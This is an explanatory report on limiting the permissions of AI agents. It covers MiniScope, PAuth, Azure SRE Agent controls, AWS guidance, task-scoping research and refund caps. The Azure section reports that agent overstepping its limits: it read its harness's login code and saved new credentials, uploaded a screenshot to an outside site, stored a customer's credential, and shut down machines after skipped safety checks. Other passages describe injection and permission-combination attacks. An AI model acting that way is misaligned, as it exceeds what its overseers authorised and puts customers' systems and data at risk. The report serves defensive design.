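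Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first, then deciding on further access once the agent knows what it needs. For the failing test, the agent could read the project before asking to change anything. This would make the later request more specific, though an attacker could still influence it.

### Harmful actions that fit the task

MiniScope's guarantee does not cover attacks that stay within a permission the user has granted. Such an attack could make the agent use a different method in the same scope, or the same method with different arguments. For example, an agent with permission to send a reply about Friday could instead send the contents of the inbox to a stranger. Zhu and colleagues say they chose broad permissions on purpose, because users who have to approve access to every resource may start approving requests without reading them. They propose checks on a call's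 arguments as an optional addition.

PAuth would block the message to a stranger if the user's request named the intended recipient, though it would have less control over the message's text. Its programs can use fixed values, tool results and arithmetic, but they have no obvious way to describe text that the agent composes after reading something. A mail service would apparently have to accept any text or ask the user to check it.

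Even a number that PAuth checks can be harmful. In one shopping task, the user asks the agent to order and pay for headphones if they are in stock and cost less than 150 dollars. The slice for the payment requires the headphones to cost less than 150 dollars, but it authorises payment of the shopping cart's total. If the cart already contained a laptop, the agent could pay for that too, and every check would pass. A dishonest shop could also inflate the total. Sharma and colleagues exclude cases in which a service lies about its own data, treating them as business disputes that an authorisation system cannot resolve.

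Other harms come from combinations of calls. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document and then sends an external message. Each action has its own permission, and neither permission forbids the resulting leak. MiniScope would grant both permissions for a task that needed both. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a related point about long tasks, where the agent keeps revising its plan. Checking the next call can show that it is allowed, but not that the revised plan still does what the user asked.

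Repeating a permitted action can also do harm. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has permission to buy one item. The purchase times out, and the agent tries again without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded. Each attempt fits the task, but the user may receive two items. PAuth is meant to leave no permission behind once a task is complete, but after a timeout the agent cannot tell whether the purchase went through.

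## Azure SRE Agent and permissions for business operations

MiniScope and PAuth are research systems, but companies already let agents change live systems and have to limit them with existing controls. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent does site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running, for customers of the Azure cloud service. It reads logs, looks for the cause of a fault, and can restart a service or shut down a server. The agent can't do this job without access to live systems, so customers can't protect those systems from its mistakes by cutting it off.

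In August 2026, after running the agent in production for a year, Microsoft published *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal), an engineering account of the agent's limits.

### Four mistakes without an attacker

In an early test, the agent's GitHub login expired while it was submitting a code change. The agent read the source code of the program that ran it, worked out how that program logged in, asked a researcher to complete a new login, and saved the new credentials to a file. In another case, it needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition website. This was a test image, but the agent could have uploaded a customer's data the same way.

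The agent also found a credential in a customer's code. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to its long-term memory, with a note never to use it. In the fourth case, it had instructions to shut down virtual machines after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent recalled that a shutdown had been safe in a similar case and went ahead with it.

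Strict network rules would have stopped the upload but not the shutdown, because there the agent used valid access for its intended purpose, but without enough evidence. Microsoft concludes that an agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits, so the limits must be set where the agent cannot change them.

### Runtime controls outside the model

Microsoft at first put the agent's loop, tools, credentials and any code the model wrote on one machine, which let the agent read the login code. Now the loop runs in a trusted service, while the tools and the model's code run in a microVM reserved for that agent. The agent can start programs and inspect files in the microVM, but it can't reach the software that sets its policy or fetches its credentials. A proxy outside the microVM blocks outbound connections unless a rule allows them.

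As with Claude Code's masking, programs in the microVM get a stand-in for a credential, and the proxy replaces it with a real, short-lived one. Microsoft's stand-ins are narrower, because each works only once, for one tool call, destination and operation. A stand-in can be limited to a single GitHub project, for example. Microsoft does not explain whether the proxy would also reject a request carrying an attacker's own key. Hidden instructions could use such a request to get files out of Claude Cowork.

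A secret can also enter the microVM as ordinary data, so Microsoft's security documentation goes too far in calling credential theft "structurally impossible". The customer's credential was in a code file that the agent had permission to read. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it. The surrounding software can also have flaws. MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records a flaw in the agent's gateway that could reveal information.

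### Identity, access levels and roles

Each agent has its own account in Azure, called a managed identity. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, this identity has no access until the customer assigns it resource groups, which are collections of related servers, databases and other resources. The customer also chooses a permission level. The Reader level lets the agent inspect resources and logs, and the Privileged level also lets it change resources of the types it finds in those groups.

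Even at the Reader level, the agent can close alerts and change monitoring settings, usually across the customer's whole subscription, because both levels include a role that allows this. Closing an alert by mistake does not change any server, but it may cause staff to miss a fault. The levels are also coarse, because a customer can withdraw the agent's access to a resource group but cannot remove individual permissions within it.

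If the agent lacks a permission, it can ask to use an administrator's permissions for one operation. Afterwards it returns to its own identity. The agent's users also have roles. A Reader can only view its conversations, a Standard User can give it tasks, and only an Administrator can approve an action. In Microsoft's example, an engineer asks the agent to fix a configuration problem, the agent drafts a fix, and a manager approves it before the agent carries it out.

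Without such roles, a junior engineer could use the agent to make changes that the engineer isn't permitted to make. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. Microsoft's rule is that the agent must never extend the authority of the person asking, though the environment may restrict it.

In November 2026, Microsoft extended the agent to AWS and Google Cloud, where each cloud's own permissions determine what the agent can reach. Selecting "Write" for a Google Cloud connection doesn't give the agent any access beyond its Google Cloud permissions. Microsoft also previewed a version that diagnoses problems and proposes fixes but doesn't make them. It uses the developer's own identity and asks before reading anything. Microsoft can confine this version much more tightly because it never has to change a live system.

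### Which actions wait for a person

In August, Microsoft said its production rule lets the agent read freely, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. It considers human review the right limit for irreversible actions with serious consequences, but finds the rule too blunt for everything else. For example, restarting a disposable test machine needs the same approval as restarting a server that many other services depend on.

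In Review mode, the agent asks an administrator before it changes anything in Azure. Customers can also choose the looser Autonomous mode, in which the agent makes any change its identity permits and reports afterwards. Microsoft's documentation recommends Review mode for production incidents, yet new incident response plans default to Autonomous. Even in Review mode, the approval buttons cover only Azure operations, so the agent can send an email or post a message without approval unless the customer adds another control.

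Administrators can also block particular tools or commands, such as any Azure command containing the word "delete". These rules match text, and a rule for shell commands does not cover Python, so the customer needs a separate rule to block Python scripts that delete things. According to Microsoft, any user can add a rule that lets a tool run without approval in one conversation, unless an administrator has blocked that tool. This seems to let a Standard User skip an approval that only an Administrator could give.

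An administrator can also install a hook, a check that runs before a tool call and can override even a block. A hook can rely on a language model, so a model's judgement may override a fixed rule. Microsoft logs each override, but the log only helps after the override has happened.

Microsoft suggests that customers start in Review mode and watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks. They can then switch to Autonomous mode for situations where they consistently approve the proposals. This is sensible if someone has really checked the proposals, but approvals given out of habit would produce the same record.

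Microsoft is also building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current. Actions with low scores would go ahead, and the rest would wait for a person. The guard should have stopped the agent from shutting down the virtual machine, because two of the five checks were missing. But the agent used a route that the approval rules did not cover, so a guard would need to cover every route. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design and compares it with Claude Code's auto mode. It gives no figures on how well its controls work.

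### A refund agent with two caps

Microsoft's rules mostly concern types of operation, but many business limits concern amounts. Suppose a shop's agent answers complaints and may issue up to 50 refunds a day, each of up to $100. If the shop writes these caps only in the agent's instructions, nothing enforces them. If the refund service enforces both caps, the agent can pay out at most 50 × $100 = $5,000 a day, whatever it reads or decides.

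This limit holds only if the service keeps one count for all copies of the agent and the agent has no other way to pay. An agent that also held the payment company's key could bypass the service. A sandbox can help by making the refund service the only payment system the agent can reach. If the service counts refunds by calendar day, the agent could issue 50 just before midnight and 50 just after, for a total of $10,000 within minutes. Counting over the previous 24 hours would prevent this.

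Wrong refunds below the caps still go through. The agent might refund a customer who returned nothing, or pay a $400 claim in four parts. The shop could prevent some of these errors by allowing one refund per order, up to the price paid, and only to the original card. But a similar rule couldn't determine whether a vase arrived broken, because the shop's records don't include that, so the agent or a person has to judge.

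### AWS's three places for limits

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* divides an agent's limits among its service role, the single transaction and the user it represents.

The service role is the identity the agent runs under, and it sets the broad limits on the agent's access. For the refund agent, it might allow access to orders and the refund service but not to staff records. AWS recommends adding a permission ceiling that holds even if someone later changes the role's own rules, because an agent that can edit those rules could otherwise give itself more access.

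Transaction limits apply to one piece of work. The refund agent could receive a credential that covers a single complaint and expires after a short time, which AWS recommends setting at 15 to 60 minutes. User limits come from the person the agent represents, so an agent working for a clerk who handles only French orders could not refund a German order, even though its service role covers both.

An operation has to satisfy all three sets of limits. AWS can also restrict a credential by region, time, network or the labels on a resource. None of these conditions refers to a sum of money, so the shop would still have to enforce the $100 cap in the refund service.

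AWS advises companies to base an agent's permissions on logs of what it has used, and to review those permissions every quarter. This works well for finding unused access, but less well for finding access that the agent used and should never have had, because the logs would make that access look necessary. AWS also warns against adding a permission every time the agent hits an error, since people rarely remove it later.

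### Role ceilings, a task classifier and forbidden combinations

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes giving an agent a tool for a task only if the tool passes three tests. First, the tool must be within the maximum permissions set for the employee's department. Second, a classifier that reads the request but takes no instructions from the agent must predict that the task needs the tool. Third, adding the tool must not create a forbidden combination, such as reading a company database and sending requests to the open web.

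The forbidden combinations address what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with outsiders. A refund agent needs all three, because it looks up customers' orders, reads their messages and replies to them. Noyan's example policy exempts customer service, one of the departments that deal most with outsiders, from the rule against combining database access with external email.

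To develop the proposal, Noyan had a language model write 600 requests from employees of a fictional company with six departments. The model then labelled each request with which of 15 permissions it needed. A human reviewer independently labelled 60 of the requests, and the two sets of labels agreed closely, scoring 0.917 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

At first, 46 of the generated requests needed a permission outside the department's ceiling. After Noyan changed the rules and generated the requests again, only three did. This shows that invented requests can expose gaps in a written policy. The drop is not evidence that the agents became safer, because many of the changes gave departments more access, such as letting engineering agents read email. Noyan also notes that the result does not prove how well the design performs.

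A follow-up, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested the design on 100 of the same requests. It gives each permission a risk weight from 1 to 3, for a total of 31. Compared with granting every permission for every task, department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of this weight. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%, but left 23 of the 100 tasks without a permission they needed. The reduction is only meaningful alongside the number of tasks missing permissions, because a system that granted nothing would remove 100% of the weight.

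Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable classifier should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and meet a standard for precision. None of the settings met both conditions. At comparable settings, a small model trained for the job withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, given only six examples, withheld a necessary permission in 11% and granted an unnecessary one in 42%. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so a current model may well do better on both measures.

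The rules against forbidden combinations removed nothing more after the classifier had run. When Noyan removed the classifier to simulate a successful attack on it, these rules blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of those in the data department. Fifty-six of the blocked tasks needed at most one of the two permissions in the forbidden combination, but the department's ceiling included both. Noyan suggests applying the rule only when an agent tries to use the second permission, but has not tested this.

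No agent carried out these tasks, and none of the requests was malicious. The data can therefore show whether a classifier reproduces the labels, but not whether it would resist an attacker or whether the labelled permissions would be enough in practice. Those permissions may often be too few for the kind of work Azure SRE Agent does. Noyan gives the example of an agent that reads a ticket about a fault and only then finds that it needs to inspect and run the code.

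### Do task permissions conflict with containment?

Bhushan's VentureBeat article *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (2026) contrasts the July 2026 tests at OpenAI and AISI. Bhushan calls OpenAI's a failure of containment and AISI's a failure of authority, because AISI's agents could do more than anyone meant to authorise. Bhushan proposes passing on less authority at each step from the person to the agent and its tools, and recording who authorised each action.

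The AISI case supports containment more than this contrast suggests, because the same firewall rule would fix AISI's open internet connection whether one calls it missing containment or excess authority. The refund agent is a clearer example of Bhushan's point, since no firewall can distinguish a justified refund from an unjustified one. A record of authorisation would not show whether a refund was justified either, because the shop had authorised the agent to make refunds of that size.

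In the O'Reilly article *When One Task Becomes Another*, Soto (2026) discusses agents that keep a legitimate goal but find workarounds beyond their original authority. Soto wants a system outside the agent to authorise the work again whenever the task changes in an important way. This would suit Azure SRE Agent's GitHub login, where the task changed from submitting a code change to obtaining a new credential. It would probably not have prevented the virtual machine's shutdown, because only the evidence changed, while the task stayed the same.

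Soto's proposal also requires someone to define what counts as an important change. If the agent decides, it may not recognise its own workaround as one. But if every new tool or file counts, users will face constant prompts.

Anthropic advises designing "for containment at the environment layer first" and only then influencing the model's behaviour. This puts hard limits ahead of instructions and training, but it doesn't put sandboxes ahead of permissions. Anthropic also recommends restricting what an agent's tools can do, and observes that a company can use an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live data. A refund cap enforced by the refund service is also a hard limit, and Bhushan calls sandboxes a necessary baseline, so the three positions are largely compatible.

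Anthropic warns that custom software is often the weak point. This warning applies to nearly every limit on business tasks, because no standard component comes with a shop's refund policy built in. It applies less to a check that compares an amount with 100, which takes a few lines of code, than to a rule meant to recognise every command that might delete a server. A company can reduce the danger by stating its limits as amounts, counts and record numbers wherever the work allows.

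Maximal containment, which removes every connection an agent could misuse, conflicts with business permissions. It suits an agent that analyses a file and returns a report. Azure SRE Agent and the refund agent have to change things outside their sandbox, so a stricter sandbox leaves more of their work to a person. For such agents, containment is most useful for closing every route out of the sandbox except the one where the company enforces its business limits.

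### The costs of task limits

A language model can now draft a policy quickly, but someone who knows the business has to decide what the policy should allow. Noyan's first ceilings came from a careful reading of the company's policy and still failed to account for some ordinary work. The rules also need maintenance. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* describes a design in which the company's application grants permissions for a task and deletes them when the task ends, so the agent keeps its access if the deletion fails.

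Auth0, which sells authorisation software and so has an interest in task-based permissions, concedes that narrow permissions interrupt legitimate work. In its example, a user asks an agent to schedule a meeting and then to send the agenda, which needs another permission. The shop's cap of 50 refunds a day can similarly delay legitimate refunds. If 60 customers deserve a refund in one day, ten have to wait for the next day or for a member of staff. Raising the cap to 500 would end the wait but increase the largest possible daily loss from $5,000 to $50,000.

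The original caps would still let the agent pay out $150,000 in wrong refunds over 30 days. A less extreme fault would be harder to notice. If one refund in ten were wrong and these averaged $60, the shop would lose $300 a day, or $9,000 over 30 days, without anything unusual in the daily totals. Spot checks can find this kind of error. Checking five of the day's 50 refunds at random would give about a 42% chance of seeing at least one of the five wrong ones. Repeating the check every day for a week would raise that chance to about 98%.

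Spot checks would come too late for some of Azure SRE Agent's work. Restarting one of 20 servers is routine, but restarting all 20 within a minute would take the service down. Microsoft plans a guard that scores each action by its operation, target and evidence, but does not mention counting earlier actions, so each restart could pass as low-risk. A limit on how many servers may be down at once would stop the agent before it restarted them all.
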